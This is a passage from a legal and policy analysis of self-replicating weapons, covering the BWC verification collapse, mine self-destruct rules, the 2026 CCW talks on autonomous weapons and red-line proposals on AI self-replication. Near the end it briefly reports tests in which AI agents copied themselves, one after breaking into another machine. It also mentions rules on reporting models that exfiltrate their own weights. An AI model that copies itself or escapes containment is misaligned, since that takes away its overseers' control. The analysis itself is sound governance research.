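Negotiators began work on an inspection system for biological weapons in 1995 and had a 218-page draft by 2001. On 25 July that year the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not accept it, even with changes. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the reasons. Inspectors can list and visit every plant that makes the ingredients of chemical weapons, because the number of plants is limited and they need recognisable equipment. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be used for weapons work,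 and the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites. Inspectors could see only a sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat, and their visits might expose trade secrets and defences against germ weapons.

Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* cites an official close to the talks who said that no other country had refused to support the draft. Elisa Harris, who coordinated biological weapons policy under President Clinton, wrote that the Clinton administration would have embraced it. Mahley's point about the number of laboratories is hard to answer, and it shows that inspections would have missed a good deal, but it doesn't show that they would have been worse than no inspections.

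Members took up verification again in 2022, when they set up a working group. By late August 2026, they had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but the part on verification mostly lists what future talks might cover. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over how far states may restrict transfers of biological materials and equipment. The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

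### Mines that must switch themselves off

The law requires some mines to stop working after a set time. A Hague convention of 1907 required unanchored contact mines at sea to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. On land, the main example is the CCW's amended mine protocol, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), which has 106 parties.

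The protocol's strictest standard applies to anti-personnel mines that armies scatter by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standard unless the army marks, fences and guards the field.

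These rules don't bind the makers of a self-copying robot, because the protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground. The timer is still the most obvious safeguard to borrow, but it works less well on something that copies itself. If each robot's 30 days begin when its parent switches it on, and each robot finishes two copies in that time, the fleet doubles every month even though every timer works. To prevent this, parents would have to pass on a fixed end date, as copies of Stuxnet did.

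A faulty timer also matters more in a weapon that copies itself. A mine that outlives its timer leaves only one mine behind, but a robot can pass the fault on to its copies. If one robot in 1,000 has a faulty timer, and its faulty copies double in number every month, they will replace the whole fleet in ten months.

### Four machines and a worm

An automated factory behind the lines might make drones day and night and build more factories. The law of war barely restricts such a factory, because it governs how armies fight and doesn't limit how many lawful weapons they own. Limits on numbers have come from arms-control treaties, such as the 1990 treaty that capped tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, which Russia left in 2023. The factory's owners must review the drones under Article 36, but the factory is not itself a weapon. The enemy may bomb it after weighing the likely harm to civilians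 who work there. Full automation would make a lawful attack easier, since fewer people would be inside.

Field robots that repair themselves with salvaged parts do not add to their number, but they still raise legal questions about property and enemy markings. An army may keep the military equipment it captures, including wrecked tanks and drones. Taking batteries from parked family cars without a pressing military need would be unlawful seizure, so the robots would have to tell military from civilian objects when they scavenge as well as when they shoot. Additional Protocol I also forbids attacking under the enemy's insignia, so a robot would have to cover the markings on any panel it took from an enemy vehicle.

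Repairs can also change the weapon. A salvaged camera may produce poorer images than the one the reviewers tested. A careful reviewer might let the robots replace wheels and batteries freely, but require them to lock their guns after any sensor repair until a person has checked the repair.

A robot that builds copies from captured material, up to a fixed limit of 100 machines, is legally much like 100 robots that an army sends out together. The commander can weigh the harm from all of them beforehand. The main question for a reviewer is whether the limit is real. A rule that each robot may build only two copies limits nothing, because the copies build two each as well. After g generations the total is

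2^(g+1) − 1

which is 15 after three generations and 2,047 after ten. Counting the whole fleet by radio would fail under jamming. A better method is for each parent to split its allowance, so that the first robot starts with 100, gives 50 to its first copy and keeps 50, and any robot left with an allowance of one stops building. The total can't pass 100 even if no two robots are in contact. If the limit holds, and the commander also restricts where the robots go and for how long, no existing rule forbids the copying.

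The same robot with no limit is the clearest breach. Its commander can't say how many copies there will be, where they will go or when they will stop, so the commander can't limit their effects as Article 51 requires. A government might argue that the robots will run out of chips. That defence is weak if it depends on how much wreckage is available, but stronger if every copy needs a chip that only the army supplies. The government might also argue that it will release the robots only on the sea floor, where they would meet only warships, but mobile robots may not stay where an army puts them. If no ordinary use of the robot were lawful, it would count as indiscriminate by nature, and the Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that customary law forbids the use of such weapons in every kind of armed conflict.

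A worm that spreads beyond its target may or may not break the rule against indiscriminate attacks. By the *Tallinn Manual*'s reasoning, Stuxnet's spread was not a breach because it did almost no harm outside its target. NotPetya's damage to civilian companies looks indiscriminate, but only if destroying data counts as an attack, and governments disagree about that.

### Who answers for the tenth generation?

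If an officer releases a self-copying robot and one of its tenth-generation descendants kills a family in a car a year later, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for the acts of members of its armed forces, and releasing the first robot was such an act.

The mine protocol makes each party responsible for all mines "employed by it" and requires that party to clear or destroy them after the fighting ends. Under the better reading, using a weapon includes using what its designers built it to do, so a similar rule for robots would also cover the copies they make. A state could still argue that the rule covered only the robots it released, because other robots built and switched on the rest. No court has had to decide this.

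Proof would also be difficult. The protocol requires newly made mines to carry their country of origin, month of production and serial or lot number. A robot built from scrap would carry these marks only if its parent added them. If both sides used similar robots and scavenged from each other's wrecks, investigators might find a machine with parts from both armies.

Convicting a person is harder still. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the officer knew nothing about that family. Commanders can be guilty of failing to control their subordinates, but that rule covers only human subordinates. Prosecutors would do better to charge the officer with releasing the robots. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to wilfully launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian losses. An officer who released robots near a town without any limit might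 meet that test, but one who released them with a tested limit after a proper review probably would not. In that case, the family might get compensation but no trial. If the enemy captured one of the robots and set it to copying, the enemy would be responsible for the copies made after that.

### Is the existing law enough?

Governments that oppose a new treaty on autonomous weapons argue that existing rules already cover every weapon. Self-replicating weapons support this argument fairly well, since Article 51 forbids their most dangerous use without mentioning robots. A list of banned machines would soon be out of date, unlike general rules. The Geneva expert group's non-binding draft of July 2026 would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited. The ICRC regards that provision as implementing the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons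 and attacks.

The ICRC nonetheless wants rules that go beyond existing law, mainly to protect people from weapons that target them directly. It has not argued for new rules on self-copying weapons, and few lawyers have. When Nasu assessed nanotechnology weapons under four basic rules of the law of war in 2012, he set aside self-copying assemblers as speculative, though he thought some of his findings might apply to them.

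The best argument for a new rule is that Article 51 applies only once an army attacks, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention forbids even developing or stockpiling biological weapons. Before an attack, the main check on a self-copying robot is a review by its own government, possibly in secret. A state that found the robot unlawful to use could still build it, keep it and test it. If the robot escaped during a test, Article 51 would not apply, because an accident in peacetime is not an attack.

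## What have states agreed about autonomous weapons?

States have agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons, on some general measures to keep people responsible for them, and on two more years of talks. None of this is binding. The expert group in Geneva adopted its final report during the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. The CCW Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November, then gave diplomats until 2028 to write an instrument, without deciding whether it will be a treaty. The expert group's draft of December 2025 never mentioned self-replicating weapons, but several of its clauses could have applied to them. Delegates cut most of those clauses in September.

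### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's members took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, and a formal expert group began work in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use.

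The principles did not settle whether new rules were needed. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) describes the argument before the Review Conference of December 2021. Ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, wanted a protocol banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any that are not predictable or explainable enough. Campaigners saw two options: negotiating a protocol within the CCW or leaving the CCW to negotiate elsewhere. The members extended the talks instead.

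In 2023 states gave the expert group three years to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the last four words left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch chaired 30 days of formal meetings and kept revising a single draft, the "rolling text". By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A year later Brazil spoke for 47 states that were ready to do so, and Algeria made a similar statement for the African members.

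The consensus rule gave the most reluctant governments their greatest power at the end of the negotiations. The December draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems opens with the statement that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government could accept a clause for two years and then reject it on the last night, when the others had to choose between a weaker text and no text.

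### The last two days

On the morning of 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft without the clause on manufacturing. According to a United Nations transcript, he removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Switzerland warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package. The American delegate was happy with the structure but wanted every statement of the law to be exact, since states have joined different treaties. In den Bosch agreed that the law had to be stated correctly but asked delegates not to be too zealous about it.

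Another United Nations transcript shows that the draft still had a clause on weapons that change their own missions on the evening of 4 September, when Turkey put its interpretation of that clause on record. The chair then recommended stopping the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight while officially remaining on its last day. The report that the group adopted did not include the clause.

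Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours" (The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

The majority accepted the cuts because they wanted a basis for negotiations. By then, 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, supported starting negotiations. Without a report, they would have gone to the Review Conference with nothing that Russia and the United States had also accepted.

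### What the final report contains

The final report, which the UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, covers much the same subjects as the December draft. The two differ most in what governments are asked to do.

The final report keeps a working description of autonomous weapons, a description the United States called one of the group's two main advances. According to a United Nations transcript, delegates argued on 1 September about adding the words "with lethal force" to it. Israel, Japan and Greece supported the addition. Belgium feared that it might exclude cyber weapons and weapons designed not to kill, and Switzerland suggested "with force" as a compromise.

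The December draft applied the law of war to the "development and use" of these weapons and asked for compliance with international law in general. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report drops the references to design and development and covers only the law of war. The narrower scope matters most away from the battlefield, because human rights law restricts police much more tightly than the law of war restricts soldiers. The ICRC warned in August that police and other security forces might also use autonomous weapons built to target people.

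The final report still restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. But according to the UN record of a preparatory meeting the following week, Brazil and the ICRC said the group had left out the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The omission does not make such weapons lawful, because Article 51 of Additional Protocol I and customary law still forbid indiscriminate attacks. It does show how little some governments would agree to, even in a non-binding text. Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, said it would not treat the report's wording as settled customary law.

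The December draft called for "human judgement and control". In September, delegates from the United States, Norway, Brazil and the ICRC described the final wording as "control and human judgement". In that order, "human" describes only the judgement. In its 1 September statement to the expert group, Human Rights Watch had asked for the word to apply to both. A government could now argue that software may exercise the control as long as a person has exercised judgement at some point. Italy said that people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly".

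**Reducing risk.** The December draft asked states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon understand what it can do. The final report asks only that the weapon's use and expected effects *can* be understood. The chair made this change because actual understanding is hard to guarantee. The report also calls for steps to reduce bias, such as errors that software learns from unrepresentative data.

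Human Rights Watch lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the losses in the final report. A weapon is predictable if its operators can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it does so consistently. It is explainable if people can find out why it attacked something, and traceable if records allow investigators to reconstruct the attack. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that every earlier version of the rolling text had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December draft contains none of these words. Ireland recalled them being in the 5 June version, and the July draft had them too. The final report therefore lost these requirements compared with the text most members had in front of them that summer, but not compared with the December draft.

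The final report keeps the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But the group deleted the reference to ethical considerations and the requirement to review a weapon again after it is modified. The American delegate said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

The Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, published a comment arguing that the report does little more than restate existing law. The ICRC was also disappointed that the group had repeated general rules without turning them into practical guidance. Both criticisms are fair, but the working description is new, and negotiators had failed for years to agree on one.

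### Testing the text on a weapon that copies itself

The table shows how the December clauses would apply to a robot that builds more armed robots. The last column draws on what delegates said about the final report.

| Clause in the December 2025 draft | Would it cover a weapon that copies itself? | What happened in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes, if nothing limits the copying | Cut |
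| Limits on duration, area and number of engagements | Yes, if they apply to all the copies together | Nobody reported a cut |
| No significant change of mission by the weapon itself | Only if nobody authorised the copying | Cut in the last hours |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Yes, but it would not stop the growth | Nobody reported a cut |
| No manufacture of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Yes, before anyone uses them | Cut on 3 September |
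| Designers must take the rules into account | Yes, at the earliest stage | Cut |
| New review after a modification | Yes, for copies that differ from the original | Cut |

The limits on scale would be the most useful for a commander. Suppose each robot may make a attacks, N₀ robots set out, the operation lasts D days and the number of robots doubles every T days. The maximum number of attacks is then

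a × N₀ × 2^(D/T)

An operation that starts with 50 robots, lasts 30 days and allows ten attacks per robot could involve at most 1,000 attacks if the robots double monthly, and 512,000 if they double every three days. A time limit therefore works well for slow copiers, the only kind that engineers could plausibly build from motors and metal, provided that the copies inherit the same end date. The December draft doesn't specify whether a limit applies to each weapon or to the whole operation. It calls for states to restrict "the scale of the operation", which supports counting all the robots together, but it also mentions the engagements that the weapons "can undertake autonomously", which a government could apply to each machine separately.

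The final report probably keeps some form of these limits, but its wording may lack detail. Norway said that the report sets out basic measures for keeping control, and nobody at the preparatory meeting said that limits on scale or provisions for deactivation had been lost. But Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and Maat for Peace, an Egyptian group, still asked for limits on time, area and targets, and for a way to disable weapons.

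The clause on mission changes would have stopped a weapon from copying itself only if the copying was unauthorised. A robot sent out to build copies does not change its mission by building them. Turkey said on the last evening that the clause did not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person had already authorised. A government could have defended copying on the same grounds. The clause would have covered a robot that began copying after its software adapted in the field, or that raised its own limit from 100 copies to 1,000.

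Deactivation does not limit the number of robots either if they copy themselves faster than their timers run out. The December draft also let states choose between an off switch and a self-destruct device, so a state could use a timer and include no way to recall the robots.

Under the December draft, states would refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. No other clause would have prohibited making the first self-copying robot. A state could keep the minimum number of weapons needed for training or countermeasures. That exception suits ordinary weapons better than self-copying ones, because the minimum might be a single robot that could produce thousands more. The clause would not have covered automated factories that make lawful drones and build more factories. Armenia said it would have liked the revised draft of 3 September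 to address the risks of transferring autonomous weapons and of their diversion to other users.

Dropping "design and development" weakens the text much more for self-copying weapons than for the ones now in use. Engineers decide whether a robot can build copies, whether the copies inherit a limit or an end date, and whether they respond to a recall signal. A commander who receives a robot with no limit on copying can't add one in the field, and can only refuse to use it. With an ordinary drone, the commander can make up for many missing design limits by launching fewer drones or sending them somewhere with no civilians.

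States that have joined Additional Protocol I must still review new weapons during development, and the American directive requires a review before development of most autonomous weapons begins. Turkey's statement shows that the text still referred to legal reviews on the last evening, although Turkey read this to mean that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations. A review might stop a robot that can copy itself without limit, but the state that wants the robot also conducts the review.

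### What governments want

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In its view, the law of war already applies, autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and each state should decide how to exercise human control. Russia wants the talks to stay in the CCW and considers other forums counterproductive. It has an obvious reason to prefer the CCW, where the consensus rule lets it block any text.

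The United States objects mainly to fixed standards. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that American delegates rejected the phrase "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argued that existing law does not require human control and that a rule requiring it could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons. In September the United States asked for more meetings, smaller groups of legal and technical experts, and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law.

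Israel opposed a binding instrument in November. In September it stressed that the report does not prejudge what comes next. In the debate on the definition, it argued that what matters is who chooses the target, not exactly when the weapon strikes, because people who have already chosen the target have made the critical judgement.

China supports developing rules within the CCW, but in September it asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. It has long relied on a narrow definition. In 2018 China described the weapons it wanted to discuss as lethal, free of human intervention from start to finish, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their abilities beyond human expectations. Hardly any weapon has all five features. A robot that could copy itself without limit would come closer to this definition than anything in use today, so China might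 accept a ban on such robots more easily than a ban on autonomous drones. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* criticises China's approach for leaving too much room for interpretation.

Austria and Brazil led the push for a treaty. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion would not resolve what the group had failed to settle. Brazil wanted a new binding protocol and said that merely extending the group's existing mandate was unacceptable. Before the Review Conference, the two countries joined Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

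News reports tend to divide the remaining countries into supporters and opponents of a treaty, but the statements their delegates made in September are more varied:

- **Norway and Switzerland** wanted negotiations aimed at a binding instrument but would also accept non-binding guidelines alongside it.
- **France** was open to negotiations but ready to accept a weaker mandate.
- **Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom** wanted progress within the CCW without insisting on a treaty.
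- **Japan and South Korea** wanted the expert group to continue, with the major military powers taking part.
- **India** wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.
- **Singapore** called a binding instrument the gold standard but thought a premature one would fail if the countries with the most capable weapons stayed out.
- **The Philippines and South Africa** wanted negotiations, and South Africa warned against moving them outside the CCW.
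- **Turkey** said the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument at all.

The ICRC wants two kinds of rules that the final report lacks. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because software may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. The other would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a drone finds it. In September the ICRC's delegate said that the group had done its job and should now negotiate.

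Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on weapons that target people. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), it argued that one year of negotiations would be enough, because states had already done much of the work.

### The November compromise

At the Review Conference, about 100 states supported adopting binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Greek site InfoCom reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that negotiators spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words. They finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

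One disputed word was "negotiate", which would have implied that states were writing a treaty. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, said some delegations objected to it, so members agreed on a different verb, reported in English as "develop" or "elaborate". Under the new mandate, the expert group has two years to write an instrument and can recommend whether it should be binding, for example as a new protocol to the CCW.

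Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how well members were applying the rest of the convention.

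The mandate is still a step forward, because the group previously had to list elements and must now produce the instrument itself. But each clause deleted in September will need consensus again, and neither mandate has made it harder for the governments that objected to those clauses to object a second time.

The consensus rule also restrains the states that use it to block proposals. If Russia or the United States had refused any mandate, supporters of a treaty would probably have taken their campaign to a forum where neither has a veto. Both countries therefore had a reason to compromise, and so did the supporters, many of whom want the major military powers to take part.

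### What Trump and Xi said about human control

The leaders of the United States and China also discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Donald Trump said afterwards that the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

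Bessent's version may also require very little, because a person can be involved in a decision without choosing the target. A Harpy crew is involved in every attack, although nobody picks the radar it hits. The same would be true of an officer who released a robot that builds copies of itself. "Human control" is a stricter phrase, but the United States had refused to accept it in Geneva eight months earlier.

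In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment, affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easier to agree on because it concerned one well-defined decision that neither country wanted to leave to a machine.

### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a treaty have a large majority in the UN General Assembly, where decisions do not require consensus. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against it. A year later the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (Perrin 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*). Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States supported both resolutions but voted against the next one in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals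 with disarmament, calling for negotiations on an instrument.

These votes overstate the support for a treaty, since the resolutions are not binding and allow for different kinds of instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, and Reuters reported about 100 at the Review Conference. By September, only 76 had said they were ready to start negotiating.

Those 76 states could start negotiations within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. A majority is 65 members, and 70 already support negotiations. But Article 8 also says the conference must adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that they still have a veto.

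Governments have negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW before. In 1996 its members agreed to an amended protocol on mines, which allowed armies to keep using mines that switched themselves off. Canada then invited states that wanted a complete ban to Ottawa, and they signed a treaty in December 1997. After the 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, Norway started separate talks that produced a ban in 18 months.

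More than 100 states joined each treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied some to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban because they feared a Russian attack. These cases support Singapore's worry about a treaty without the states that matter most. But most countries did give up both weapons, and few companies still make landmines for export.

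The precedents are less encouraging for self-copying weapons. Many poor armies and armed groups used landmines, so a ban helped even though the great powers stayed out. But the countries most able to build a self-copying robot are also the least likely to join a treaty they did not help write.

A separate treaty could, however, restore what the September report lost. The bans on mines and cluster munitions forbid states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons. Similar wording would apply to the engineers who decide whether a robot can copy itself. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, an article in Transformer by a SIPRI researcher, argues that governments are weighing a range of options besides a binding treaty. Some of them could therefore agree to limit how they design these weapons while the CCW talks in Geneva continue.

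## What rules have been proposed for self-replication, and could anyone check them?

No treaty forbids building a machine that copies itself, unless the machine counts as a biological weapon. Nanotechnology researchers began drafting rules for self-copying machines in 1999, and AI scientists have since called for limits on self-copying programs. Most of these proposals don't cover weapons, and proposals on autonomous weapons hardly mention copying. Inspectors could probably check compliance with a rule about large factories, but they have no reliable way to do so for a rule about software.

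### Rules for machines

In February 1999 Eric Drexler, Ralph Merkle and other researchers met in Monterey, California, to draft rules for machines that build things molecule by molecule. The central rule in the June 2000 version of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* is that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." Under the guidelines, developers should also keep an audit trail of the copying and encrypt each machine's building plan so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan. A faulty copy would then be useless instead of slightly different, so the machines could not evolve.

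The drafters modelled their rules on the guidelines for genetic engineering that the US National Institutes of Health issued in the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. The drafters hoped that insurers would offer discounts to developers who complied. They did not endorse a treaty, because if 99.99% of developers obeyed a ban, the other 0.01% would have the technology to themselves.

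In 2004 the Foresight Institute turned the rules into scorecards on which developers, companies and governments rate themselves. Two of the eight items for developers discourage self-replicating machines, though one allows them in "approved and controlled circumstances" without specifying who gives approval. Each item is worth five points, so a developer who ignored both could still score 30 out of 40. According to the 2004 text, existing arms-control treaties would probably not cover weapons made with the technology. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, left the monitoring of military uses mainly to governments and accepted that a sophisticated, determined adversary could get around most built-in controls.

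The 2004 definition leaves a large loophole because a machine counts as self-replicating only if it contains both the tools and the instructions for building another like itself. Nanotechnology Now, a news site, uses the word "autoproductive" for devices that need a lot of outside help to build others of their kind. A group of factories that used imported chips to build more factories would be autoproductive, so the rule would not cover it, even though this is the kind of replication engineers are closest to achieving.

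In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, proposed that states ban "re-usable armed, mobile systems without crew", starting at the development stage. He would also have banned almost all mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, including civilian ones, with exceptions for uses such as surgery and exploring other planets. Neither ban mentions copying, but together they would have covered an armed robot of almost any size that builds others, because a robot that survives its own attacks to keep building is re-usable. Altmann generally left research unrestricted but made an exception for self-replicating systems, which might be impossible to contain once a laboratory had made one.

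If governments refused a ban, Altmann wanted them to count uncrewed combat vehicles towards the limits in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, whose definitions of weapons such as tanks don't mention crews. A cap like this is the closest existing arms control comes to a limit on copying, because every copy would count towards its owner's quota. But Russia has since left the treaty.

### Rules for programs

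In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series whose founders include the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would rule out any AI system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", including one that builds new systems at least as capable as itself. The scientists asked governments to register powerful models, and to give AI products access to global markets only if their home country's laws enforce the red lines. Developers would have to prove that a model can't cross the lines.

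Some models may already have crossed this line. In the Palisade Research tests, an AI agent given a single prompt broke into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there. The person who wrote the prompt had approved the copying, but nobody assisted with it. Later proposals are less strict. The World Economic Forum (2025) would forbid only "unauthorized self-replication", so it would allow any copying that a person has ordered.

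In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 Nobel or Turing Award winners. The organisers give examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them. One would ban developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The Chinese company Z.ai signed the call, even though its GLM-5.2 model could carry out the whole copying sequence in Anthropic's tests. The deadline is less than a month away, and no government appears to have announced an agreement.

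The European Union already has a rule that requires companies to report copying, but it does not forbid copying. The EU's AI Act sets duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show they comply by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). A company that follows the code must tell the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that one of its models was involved in a serious security breach, which includes a model moving its own weights out of secure storage. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of the four risks that companies must always assess.

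Following the code is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but companies that don't follow it must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission has had the power to enforce those requirements since August 2026. According to a statement on the same site, the safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its requirements. The reporting rule also does little about models whose makers have published the weights, such as the Qwen models that copied themselves in tests, because published weights have no secure storage to escape from.

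AI companies have also set limits for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to define thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Several once had a threshold for self-copying. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, included one for a model that could rent computers and run copies of itself on them, but the February 2025 version dropped it. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint that triggers more testing. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed replication as a subject for further research and set no threshold for it.

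The companies still have thresholds for hacking, which a program needs to spread to machines that nobody has given it. The Global Call quotes OpenAI's rule that it will halt further development of a model with critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. By December 2026 OpenAI had rated two of its GPT-6 models critical, and at least one of them is publicly available, so the rating does not necessarily keep a model off the market.

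### Weapons in one list, copying in another

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would have to obey | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute, 2000 | Machines that can copy themselves in nature | Developers who choose to | Not exempt, but left mostly to governments |
| Altmann, 2005 | Re-usable armed robots and almost all very small ones | States that signed a treaty | The main target |
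| IDAIS, 2024 | AI able to copy itself without human approval and assistance | Nobody until governments pass laws | Not mentioned |
| Global Call, 2025 | As an example, AI able to copy itself without authorisation | Nobody until governments agree | Autonomous weapons are a separate example |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025 | No ban on copying, but companies must report escapes | Companies that sign | The AI Act exempts purely military systems |

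The Global Call's example for autonomous weapons would prohibit using weapons to kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability", but it doesn't mention copying. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes an expert meeting that proposed red lines in seven areas, and it also lists loss of control separately from autonomous weapons. The Geneva expert group's December 2025 draft, the most detailed text on autonomous weapons, doesn't mention copying either.

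Because of this split, an army could multiply its robots without breaking either kind of rule. The rules on self-copying AI prohibit unauthorised copying, but a commander who orders the robots to multiply has authorised it. The robots could also copy themselves freely without breaking the rules on autonomous weapons, which prohibit attacks without human control, as long as they waited for a person to approve each attack. If the robots chose their own targets, the rules on autonomous weapons would apply to their attacks but still not to their number. A clause requiring a named person to set the maximum number of copies before the first robot starts would close most of this gap.

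### Limits built into the machine

Engineers could also build limits into the machines themselves. The Foresight guidelines suggest several, each of which deprives a machine of something it needs to copy itself.

In von Neumann's scheme, every machine carries a tape that describes it. In a broadcast design, the owner keeps the tape and sends the instructions by radio, so a machine that loses the signal stops building. Freitas and Merkle thought this would nearly eliminate copying outside a controlled, artificial setting. But a machine can record the broadcast. Kemeny estimated that the whole description takes up less than 19 kilobytes, so a cheap memory chip would be enough to make the machine independent. Encrypting the broadcast would keep an enemy from sending its own plans, but it would not stop the owner from storing the instructions in the machines.

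Designers could make every copy depend on a part that the machines can't make. This works only if the part is hard to replace, steal or salvage. Ordinary chips are a poor choice, since Nvidia's small computers keep turning up in Russian drones despite export controls. A special chip that the robot needs to start, made by a single supplier, would be better. But this would not limit an army that owned the chip plant, and an engineer with access to the software could remove the check for the chip.

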